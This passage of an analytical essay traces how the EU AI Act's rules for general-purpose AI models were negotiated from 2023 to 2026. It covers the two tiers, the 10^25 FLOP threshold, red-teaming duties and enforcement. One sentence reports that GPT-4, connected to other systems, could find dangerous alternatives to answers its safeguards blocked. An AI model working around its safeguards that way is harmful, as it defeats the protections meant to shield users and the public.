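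The description was accurate, but it does not show the second set of rules was unnecessary. The presidency had already removed the worst overlap when it dropped the separate tier for popular chatbots. The three governments' own plan also included special duties for models and a body to check them, so it differed from the Spanish draft more in strictness than in structure.

The second objection was that the tiers departed from the Act's risk-based approach. According to Mangin's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, France, Germany and other governments wanted the rules to depend on the risk posed by AI systems, not by the models inside them. The Future of Life Institute replied that "controls begin upstream", with the developer of the model.

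For example, a company that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model can filter the chatbot's answers. But if the model can be prompted to write malicious code, the filter protects only that chatbot. An attacker can reach the same model through another product, so only the model's developer can fix the fault for everyone.

That is a good reason for duties on models, but it applies to weak models as well as powerful ones, so it supports the baseline tier more than the upper one. In the Council of the EU's note of 17 October, the presidency had justified the upper tier by the possible systemic risk of poorly understood capabilities. If developers do not know what a model can do, nobody can assign all of its risks to particular uses in advance.

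The third objection, as Kohn and van Neerven summarise it, was the fear that regulation would slow innovation by European developers just as they were catching up. They mention that Aleph Alpha had recently secured a funding commitment of $500 million. The likely cost of compliance was small compared with that sum, but it would not have been small for every start-up.

According to The Decoder, citing Reuters, the governments also worried that a code binding only the large, mostly American providers could reduce trust in smaller European ones. Customers might have preferred a model that had passed the stricter checks. This was an argument for applying the same rules to everyone, and it undercut the claim that the rules had no commercial value. A small developer worried about trust could also have accepted the stricter duties voluntarily.

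### The joint paper of 18 November

On Saturday 18 November, the three governments circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), as a "non-paper", an informal document that sets out a position for discussion. They thanked the presidency for its efforts but rejected its central idea, saying they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models". They gave no separate reason for opposing it.

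France, Germany and Italy argued that the Act should regulate applications and "not the technology as such". They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, which people can put to specific uses. For the foundation models underlying these systems, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could draw on the G7 Hiroshima process's principles for AI developers and on Article 69 of the draft Act, which dealt with voluntary codes.

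The mandatory part was the model card, a short document describing what a model does and where it fails. Every developer of a foundation model would have to publish one, following the best practices of other developers. The governments' examples of its contents were:

- the number of parameters;
- the intended use and possible limitations;
- the results of studies on bias;
- red-teaming to assess security.

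These examples weaken the claim that risks lie only in applications. Studying a model's bias or testing its security means looking for faults in the model itself. So France, Germany and Italy accepted that developers should look for such faults, and objected mainly to a law that would prescribe how to do it and punish those who did not.

A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches to it, and it would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period without correcting the breaches, the EU could create a system of sanctions after analysing the failures and carrying out an impact assessment.

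One advantage of the plan was that a code is easier to revise than a law, which mattered because methods for testing models were immature. But the governments did not say how long the observation period would last, and an impact assessment would have taken further time. Only breaches of transparency could lead to sanctions, so a developer that honestly reported poor security on its model card would have given the EU no ground to start preparing them.

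### Three large states and the Council's voting rule

Table.Media expected that statutory rules for foundation models would not win a qualified majority in the Council with Germany, France and Italy opposed. Under the EU treaties, such a majority requires at least 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The three countries have about 47% of the population, so even if all the other governments had supported the tiers, they would have represented only about 53%.

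A blocking minority must also include at least four member states. Otherwise the majority counts as reached even if the population threshold is not met. France, Germany and Italy therefore could not block the Act alone, but any fourth government, even Malta's, could have helped them do so by voting against or abstaining. Mangin's report that "several" governments opposed the tiers suggests that they might have found one. Other governments took the opposite side. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, publicly argued for regulation, according to Silicon UK.

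The presidency also had political reasons to avoid a vote. The Council had adopted its 2022 position unanimously, and outvoting the EU's three largest economies on a major industrial law would have been a considerable risk. But the Parliament could also block the Act, so a plan that satisfied only the three governments would have failed.

### The Parliament's answer

The Parliament had considered a concession before the joint paper appeared. On 15 November its co-rapporteur Brando Benifei suggested that leaving the model rules to a future AI body and implementing acts, rather than including them in the Act, might break the deadlock. He called this "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. His suggestion resembled a Spanish plan that the Parliament had opposed, which would have let the Commission set the criteria for the upper tier later.

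An official of the Parliament called the joint paper "a declaration of war" in an anonymous comment to Euractiv (2023). On Monday 20 November the presidency said only that it appreciated the contribution and would keep working towards an agreement, while the Parliament's shadow rapporteurs called off a meeting planned for that day, Table.Media reports. In *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), published the same day, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch called it highly irresponsible to put the whole Act at risk in order to exempt generative AI.

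The Parliament drew another argument from events at OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before the three governments circulated their paper. According to Silicon UK, Benifei concluded that Europe could not rely on "voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". The Spanish tiers would not have prevented the crisis, because it was about who controlled the company and no model had caused it. But the crisis showed how quickly the people behind a voluntary commitment can lose their positions, which is a weakness of self-regulation.

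### The Commission's text of 19 November

On 19 November, a day after the joint paper, the Commission circulated a compromise that kept two tiers. It dropped the term "foundation model" and distinguished between "general-purpose AI models" and "general-purpose AI systems". The three governments had asked for a distinction between models and systems, although the Spanish draft had also made one.

According to DLA Piper, the Commission defined a general-purpose AI model as one able to "[competently] perform a wide range of distinctive tasks", regardless of how its provider released it. The bracketed word was still under discussion. The definition covered models trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word. It no longer required a model to be "large", as the Spanish draft had. The definition of a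 system no longer mentioned a user interface.

All providers would have to keep up-to-date technical documentation in the form of model cards, an idea also found in the joint paper. Providers of models with a systemic risk would have additional monitoring obligations. Kohn and van Neerven report that computing power would at first be the measure of that risk, an approach the presidency had taken in October and apparently abandoned in November.

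In October the presidency had justified the upper tier by citing systemic risk. The Commission then made systemic risk the name of the legal category, which partly answered the objection that the tiers had nothing to do with risk. The scheme now looked more risk-based, but the threshold was still based on compute, and the change did not establish that the models above it were the dangerous ones.

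The Commission was also to draw up non-binding codes of practice, which companies could use to show they complied with the Act. Kohn and van Neerven found no mention of sanctions. This omission was a large concession to the three governments, because without penalties, a legal duty to publish a model card would have differed little from the one they had proposed.

Representatives of the institutions discussed the text on 21 November but did not agree on it. According to DLA Piper, the Parliament's negotiators accepted codes of practice in a working document of 24 November, but only if the codes complemented binding transparency rules for all foundation models and were written by small companies, civil society and academics.

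Three days later another technical meeting ended without progress. The Parliament wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact for models with systemic risks, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The Parliament was willing to exclude models used in basic research and to let the criteria for the tiers change with the technology. The presidency answered that it would not go beyond codes of conduct.

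Six technology and industry associations, including CCIA and BSA, wrote to the negotiators the same day. They complained that definitions were diverging and unclear, and asked for co-regulation, in which companies and authorities develop the rules together. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged France, Germany and Italy to stop delaying the law.

### The presidency's text for 1 December

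On 28 November the presidency sent the ambassadors a stricter text than the one it had given the Parliament in its answer the day before. In the Council of the EU's 28 November note, the presidency assured governments that the proposal contained "only very limited obligations" and relied on codes of practice. But the attached articles made the obligations binding and gave the Commission power to fine companies.

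Providers could use the codes to comply with these duties. The Commission would invite providers to help write them, and civil society could support the work. Once the Commission approved a code, a provider that followed it would be presumed to meet the obligations it covered. A provider could refuse to join, but would then have to show the Commission that it complied in another adequate way.

This was a compromise between the two positions. Developers would have had considerable influence over the details, as France, Germany and Italy wanted, but the duties would not have been voluntary. The Parliament got less of what it wanted on who drafted the code, since the Commission would not have had to involve small companies, civil society or academics. Developers in the baseline tier would have had to join only the part of the code on transparency. They could have opted into the full code, which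 partly met the concern that customers would trust smaller European models less.

A model would enter the upper tier if it had high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the EU market, or if the AI Office decided it was equivalent. The presidency defined high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Unlike the October definition, this one covered models at the state of the art, and it did not rely on a shifting average as the November draft had.

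The law would presume such capabilities in models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (printed as "10~26" in the note). GPT-4 was below that threshold but matched the definition because it was the most advanced model of the time. Its compute figure alone would not have kept OpenAI out of the upper tier, because a provider had to notify the Commission within two weeks if its model met the definition.

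The market impact test was left over from the October tier for popular systems. The presidency applied the threshold of 10,000 business users to models instead of systems and dropped the alternative of 45 million end users. The test did not fit the definition of systemic risk, which covered only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of an ordinary but popular model would have had to notify the Commission and could then have argued, with good reason, that the model posed no systemic risk.

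Providers in the upper tier had to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Commission would have learned from the incident reports about harm that tests had missed. But the presidency no longer required adversarial testing (red-teaming). Providers had to describe any such testing in their technical documentation "where applicable", so a provider that had done none could have left the entry blank.

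In the baseline tier, the presidency kept model evaluation, documentation and the copyright duties. It dropped the October requirement that providers enable downstream companies to test the model. Those companies would still have received information about the model's capabilities and limits, but this provision would not have entitled them to the access they needed to check that information.

**Enforcement.** As in the November scheme, officials or independent experts could test a model. If an evaluation raised serious concern about a systemic risk, the AI Office could require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. The maximum fine was still an unspecified percentage of worldwide turnover. The presidency proposed that fines should begin a year after the Commission adopted the necessary implementing acts. The three governments had also demanded no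 sanctions at first, but the presidency's fines would not have required a new law or evidence of repeated breaches.

The presidency also softened the rules for models built into the largest online platforms and search engines. In a draft recital, it presumed that these models met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, because the Digital Services Act already required the platforms to manage their systemic risks. The presumption would not hold if significant risks emerged that the Digital Services Act did not cover. This would have spared a company like Google some duplicate work, but a platform's risk assessment would not necessarily have examined what the same model could do outside the platform.

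Earlier in November, the presidency had proposed abolishing exemptions for open-source models, according to Mangin, but it now asked the ambassadors whether they could accept one for open-source models without systemic risk. It also asked whether the codes for the upper tier could cover measurements of energy use, a modest step towards the Parliament's environmental demands.

The table compares the presidency's early November draft and supervision scheme with the two rewrites. "Not reported" means the published accounts do not mention the point.

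| | Spanish draft and scheme, 5–7 November | Commission text, 19 November | Presidency text, 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | High-impact foundation models | General-purpose AI models with a systemic risk | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
| Test for the upper tier | The Commission would set criteria within 18 months | Compute, at first | Capabilities (presumed above 10^26 FLOP), 10,000 business users, or designation |
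| Documentation for all models | Yes | Yes, in model cards | Yes; model cards possible |
| Systemic risk assessment | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Red-teaming | Yes, by internal or outside testers | Not reported | No duty; documentation of any testing |
| Public record of upper-tier models | Registration by the provider | Not reported | List published by the Commission |
| Codes of practice | Not reported | Yes | Yes, as one way to comply |
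| Sanctions | Yes | Not mentioned | Fines, with a delayed start |
| Source | Kohn and van Neerven; Akin | Kohn and van Neerven; DLA Piper | Council of the EU |

The biggest loss for safety was the removal of the duty to red-team the most powerful models. Without it, a provider could have met its duty to assess systemic risks with other methods, and the AI Office would have had to order its own evaluation to learn what red-teaming would reveal. The three governments had included red-teaming among their examples for model cards, so the presidency could probably have kept some form of it without abandoning the compromise.

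The ambassadors debated the text intensely on 1 December. France still wanted "regulated self-regulation", while some other governments were more flexible, according to Table.Media. The ambassadors approved a revised mandate that day, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* reports, and the presidency was confident that it could regain the support of France, Germany and Italy. By 6 December the negotiators were working on another version, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), with changes marked against the second version of the Commission's compromise.

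## The December 2023 agreement: what survived of the proposals

The last planned trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and ended late on Friday 8 December with a political agreement on the whole AI Act. The dispute over foundation models had nearly ended the talks in November, but the negotiators settled most of it in the 22-hour first session. They had provisional terms by early Thursday, according to IAPP (2023), which cites a document seen by Reuters as saying that the Commission would keep a list of models with systemic risk and that providers of general-purpose AI would publish detailed summaries of their training content.

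Police use of AI was harder to agree on. The Council wanted to allow remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public spaces, and the Parliament wanted to ban it. The negotiators adjourned on Thursday without resolving this and resumed on Friday morning. TechCrunch puts the total negotiating time at 38 hours.

Both sides had a strong reason to compromise. According to IAPP, Charlie Hawes of the law firm Bristows pointed out that if the talks had failed, they would have restarted under a Hungarian presidency, with new commissioners and possibly a very different Parliament.

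### The text of 7 December

The presidency distributed a compromise text on general-purpose AI on 7 December, between the two sessions, and Contexte leaked it. Kutterer analysed the text in January 2024, when no consolidated version of the Act was public and experts were still working on the details.

According to that analysis, every provider of a GPAI model would have to:

- keep technical documentation of the model, its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation;
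- give the companies building on the model the information they needed to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a detailed summary of the training content;
- cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

An annex listed what the documentation had to cover, including the model's architecture, its data, and the computing resources and energy used in training. The Parliament had demanded sustainability standards, but the agreement kept only the requirement to record this energy use, with no obligation to reduce it.

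Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, take corrective measures, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

A model entered this upper tier if its capabilities matched or exceeded those of the most advanced models, or if the AI Office decided it belonged there. Any model whose cumulative training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP was presumed to have such capabilities. The Commission could change the threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts. On this point the Parliament prevailed. Nine days earlier the presidency had told the ambassadors that it would insist on implementing acts, which the Parliament cannot veto.

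The agreement exempted open-source models from the documentation duties if their parameters, architecture and usage information were public. Their providers still needed a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption did not apply to models in the upper tier.

According to TechCrunch, a Commission official explained the new vocabulary at a press briefing after the deal, saying the negotiators wanted a generic term that would still fit if developers moved to a different technology.

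### Why 10^25

The compute threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in the last days of the negotiations. The presidency had proposed the higher figure on 28 November, and Kutterer notes that a paper on frontier AI had suggested the same number in July. No known model had used 10^26 FLOP, but GPT-4's estimated compute was about twice the threshold agreed in December.

It is not known who proposed the lower number. The best evidence for why it was chosen is the Commission's press briefing, where officials said they had wanted to capture roughly the frontier models of the day. They would not say whether the threshold covered GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, and maintained that the negotiators had not discussed particular models. Developers would have to calculate their own compute. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* criticised this for leaving it completely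 unclear who the stricter rules applied to.

Some of the officials very likely had GPT-4 in mind. To choose a number that captured the frontier, they had to look at estimates for existing models, and few of those estimates exceeded 10^25 at the time. But they had good reason to avoid naming a product, because a law written around one company would have been easier to attack.

The self-assessment was also stricter than it looked, because a company knows its own training compute better than any regulator does, and the Commission can designate a model that its provider has failed to report.

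A year later, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) again stated that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. The Future Society had estimated €234 million for the same amount of compute, but its figure included a year's wages and buying the chips.

### Four texts compared

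The Parliament adopted the final Act in March 2024, and the Council adopted it in May. It became Regulation 2024/1689, whose Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII contain most of the rules on the two tiers. "Not reported" in the table means the published accounts of a draft do not mention the point.

| | Options paper, 17 October | Draft articles and supervision scheme, 5–7 November | Text of 7 December | Regulation 2024/1689 |
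|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | Very capable foundation models | High-impact foundation models | GPAI models with systemic risk | GPAI models with systemic risk |
| Test | Capabilities beyond the state of the art, presumed above a compute threshold (no figure) | Criteria to be set by the Commission within 18 months | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or designation | As on 7 December |
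| Right to contest | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline duties | Documentation, benchmark tests, information and test access for downstream companies, copyright | Documentation, copyright | Documentation, information for downstream companies, copyright policy, summary of training content | As on 7 December, plus an EU representative for foreign providers |
| Upper-tier duties | Red-teaming by vetted outsiders, systemic risk assessment and reduction, audits | Red-teaming by internal or outside testers, systemic risk assessment, audits, registration | Evaluation, systemic risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | As on 7 December, with adversarial testing as part of the evaluation |
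| User numbers | Separate tier for GPAI systems with 10,000 business users or 45 million end users (provisional) | Not reported | 10,000 business users as a sign of high impact; end users counted, but no figure | Same two criteria, for use in designations |
| Enforcement | AI Office | Commission, with the AI Office and a scientific panel | AI Office within the Commission, advised by a scientific panel | Commission, through the AI Office |
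| Codes | Voluntary code on systemic risk | Not reported | A way to show compliance, until a European standard exists | As on 7 December |
| Source | Council of the EU | Taylor Wessing, Akin, Digital Watch | Kutterer | The Act; European Commission |

The adopted law's classification of models is closer to the October paper than to the November draft, but the law took the scientific panel and the Commission's central role from the November draft. Its baseline requirements omit the benchmark tests and test access that the October paper had proposed. A provider outside the upper tier must document the results of its evaluation, but the Act does not specify which tests to run or give the provider's customers a right to run their own.

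In Kutterer's account of the December text, a systemic risk had to have a significant impact on the EU market because of both its reach *and* actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The adopted definition has "or" instead of "and", a small change that may matter more than it seems. A model with few users can now pose a systemic risk if, for example, it makes an attack on a power grid much easier. With "and", its provider could have argued that the model's reach was too small.

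### What remained of the tier for popular systems

The October paper's separate tier for GPAI systems used at scale did not return, but its figure of 10,000 business users did. In October the figure was a threshold for chatbots and other products. On 28 November the presidency applied it to models, so that reaching it put a model directly in the upper tier. By 7 December it had become one of the factors the Commission weighs when it designates a model individually, and it remains one in Annex XIII of the Act. The figure very probably descends from the October tier, because it appears in one presidency text after another. However, no published document explains this history, and the Digital Markets Act, which uses the same number, could also be the source.

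The last change removed an odd result of the 28 November text, under which a company that licensed an unremarkable translation model to 12,000 European businesses would have had to notify the Commission and then argue that the model posed no systemic risk. Under the Act, the company has no such duty. The Commission may presume from the model's reach that it has a high impact on the market, but it must still decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

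Popular products built on ordinary models lost the most scrutiny. The provisions on GPAI models do not require the provider of a popular chatbot to have it red-teamed by outsiders. The provider must tell people that they are talking to a machine and mark the output as AI-generated, and the high-risk rules apply if the chatbot serves a high-risk purpose. Beyond that, the Commission can act on a popular model only by designating it as a model with systemic risk, and wide use is a weak ground for designation if the model is mediocre.

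The split in supervision that critics had called a "regulation within regulation" also survived, since national authorities enforce most rules for systems. In its later proposal to simplify the Act, the Commission tried to reduce this split by giving the AI Office oversight of AI systems built on GPAI models, as well as of AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. Its stated aim was less fragmented governance for companies that develop both models and systems, which Google had asked for in October 2023 when it objected to split enforcement.

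### How a provider can contest its classification

Compute had disappeared from the reported November draft. In the agreement it returned as a presumption, and the procedure for contesting it closely follows the October plan. It now works as follows:

1. Before starting a large training run, the provider estimates how much compute the model will need.
2. Once the model passes 10^25 FLOP, or the provider knows that it will, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission.
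3. The provider may argue that the model should not be in the upper tier, for example with evidence that its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. The upper-tier duties apply in the meantime, and end only when it accepts them.

Safety measures do not help a provider at the third step. The European Commission reasons that filters and other safeguards may make a systemic risk acceptable but do not remove the model from the category. This closes a gap in Google's October 2023 proposal.

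A provider whose model the Commission has designated by its own decision can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after that decision. The request must give reasons that have arisen since then, according to *Article 52*, the European Commission's online edition of the provision. A provider would have such a reason if the rest of the market had overtaken its model.

Kutterer expected providers to use the right to contest because the definitions are circular. The law defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, and systemic risks as risks specific to those capabilities. But OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 listed risks such as false statements, bias, disinformation and help with weapons, most of which researchers had already found in smaller models. The one clearly new risk came from connecting GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find dangerous alternatives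 to answers that its safeguards blocked. A strict reading of the law might therefore leave the strongest models with hardly any systemic risks to assess.

A strict reading would defeat the purpose of the tier. A better reading covers risks that high capability increases as well as those it creates. Small models could already suggest toxic chemicals, but a model that reliably corrects a user's mistakes poses a different danger. The Commission has made this dispute less likely by asking for evidence about capabilities, which a provider can measure more easily than the novelty of a risk.

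### Who tests the most powerful models

The presidency weakened external testing more than any other part of the October paper. It first let a provider's own team do the testing instead of vetted external testers, and on 28 November it dropped the requirement altogether.

The Act restored adversarial testing but not the October paper's register of vetted testers. A provider in the upper tier must conduct and document this testing as part of its model evaluation, using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. Kutterer's list of duties in the 7 December text does not mention it, so the negotiators may have added it while they were finishing the law. The provider can choose its own staff as testers, and a recital mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate.

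One substitute is the Commission's power to demand access to a model and evaluate it, with the help of independent experts if it wishes. This power covers more than the October audits, which were limited to transparency duties, but its use depends on the AI Office having the staff and a reason to investigate. The other substitute is the code of practice of July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their upper-tier models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception reflects the shortage of testers that Google had complained about in 2023.

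The code thus restores much of the October duty for companies that sign. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and it could argue that internal testing is adequate. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) quotes the code's warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and adds that providers are unsure what they gain from signing, apart from more trust from the Commission.

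### Too high, too low, or both

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, considered the agreement too weak. He thought the threshold of 10^25 FLOP was too high and the duties for all other models were too limited.

Hacker's criticism that the compute threshold was too high was reasonable in 2023, when at most two companies were known to have passed it. But developers keep using more compute while the threshold stays the same, so it now covers more models, which is much of what Hacker wanted.

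The baseline duties are still weak. A provider below the threshold has no duty under these rules to look for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft or report serious incidents. If the model is open-source, the provider does not have to give the authorities technical documentation either. Since most of GPT-4's known risks already existed in its smaller predecessors, such a sharp drop in duties below the threshold is hard to justify by risk alone. Cost is a better justification, since The Future Society's figures show that fixed compliance costs weigh most on the smallest developers. But while cost is a good reason to exempt providers below the threshold from running a full quality management system, it is a much weaker reason to exempt them from a basic duty to test a model and act on serious findings.

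Others complain that the upper tier includes too many models. The law firm Quinn Emanuel writes that many models much smaller than the best-known ones have passed or may pass the threshold, and that the cost of compliance makes it harder for their developers to compete. Slaughter and May warns that the Commission could be "inundated" with models in a system designed for only the most powerful.

The same threshold can also miss strong models. Pinsent Masons and Quinn Emanuel both cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built competitive models with comparatively little computing power. The company ranked DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, alongside the leading American models. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

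Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, makes this problem worse. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate such training data if the data is not public, but leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Slaughter and May also notes that a narrow model, such as one built to find security flaws in critical software, is outside the upper tier however dangerous it is, because only general-purpose models can qualify.

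Both complaints can be true, because a fixed threshold gradually captures models that are no longer exceptional, while better training methods let exceptional ones stay below it. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. The law's text supports raising it, because the upper tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, and a recital quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* calls for adjustments that reflect algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission would then have to rely on designation to bring efficient models such as DeepSeek's into the upper tier.

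### The two tiers in late 2026

A recital of the Act roughly describes the baseline tier as models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A draft had set the figure at 10^22, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

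The difference matters for small developers. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters and took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 2 trillion tokens. It fits the recital's description and would have exceeded the draft compute figure, but it falls below the final one. The figure is only indicative, so a capable model below it may still qualify, and a model above it may not if it can do only a narrow range of tasks.

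The guidelines also protect most companies that adapt someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes are significant, which the Commission normally takes to mean that they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is over 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far beyond the budget of an ordinary start-up.

The duties for both tiers began to apply on 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them and concentrated on technical exchanges with providers. Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, a product released today under a new name may also have until then.

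**Enforcement.** The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The presidency's drafts had left the percentage open. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% of 2024 revenue would be more than $10 billion. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

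The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent GPAI model providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those in the upper tier, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on models. In the scheme reported in November 2023, a provider's business customers could complain, but its employees and the public could not.

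All available evidence indicates that the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must adjust it when necessary, and its Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated a group of experts who wrote six reports on compute thresholds and other ways of classifying models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Slaughter and May still treated the threshold as current in September, and quoted the Commission's description of training compute as "an imperfect proxy".

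The delay is understandable, since raising the threshold would release some companies from their duties just as enforcement began, and providers had planned around the existing one. But it shifts work to the procedure for contesting classifications. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but lags far behind the leading models now has a good case for leaving the upper tier, and the Commission will have to examine each case separately.

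The Commission does not seem to have said how many upper-tier models there are, or to have published the list of them that Article 52 requires. Without that list, outsiders cannot check which models it treats as posing systemic risk. In 2024 the Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" developed upper-tier models. The research group Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and Bertuzzi expected tens more to pass the threshold in the months after April 2026. The legal number may be lower, because several products can come from one training run and some models are not on the EU market.
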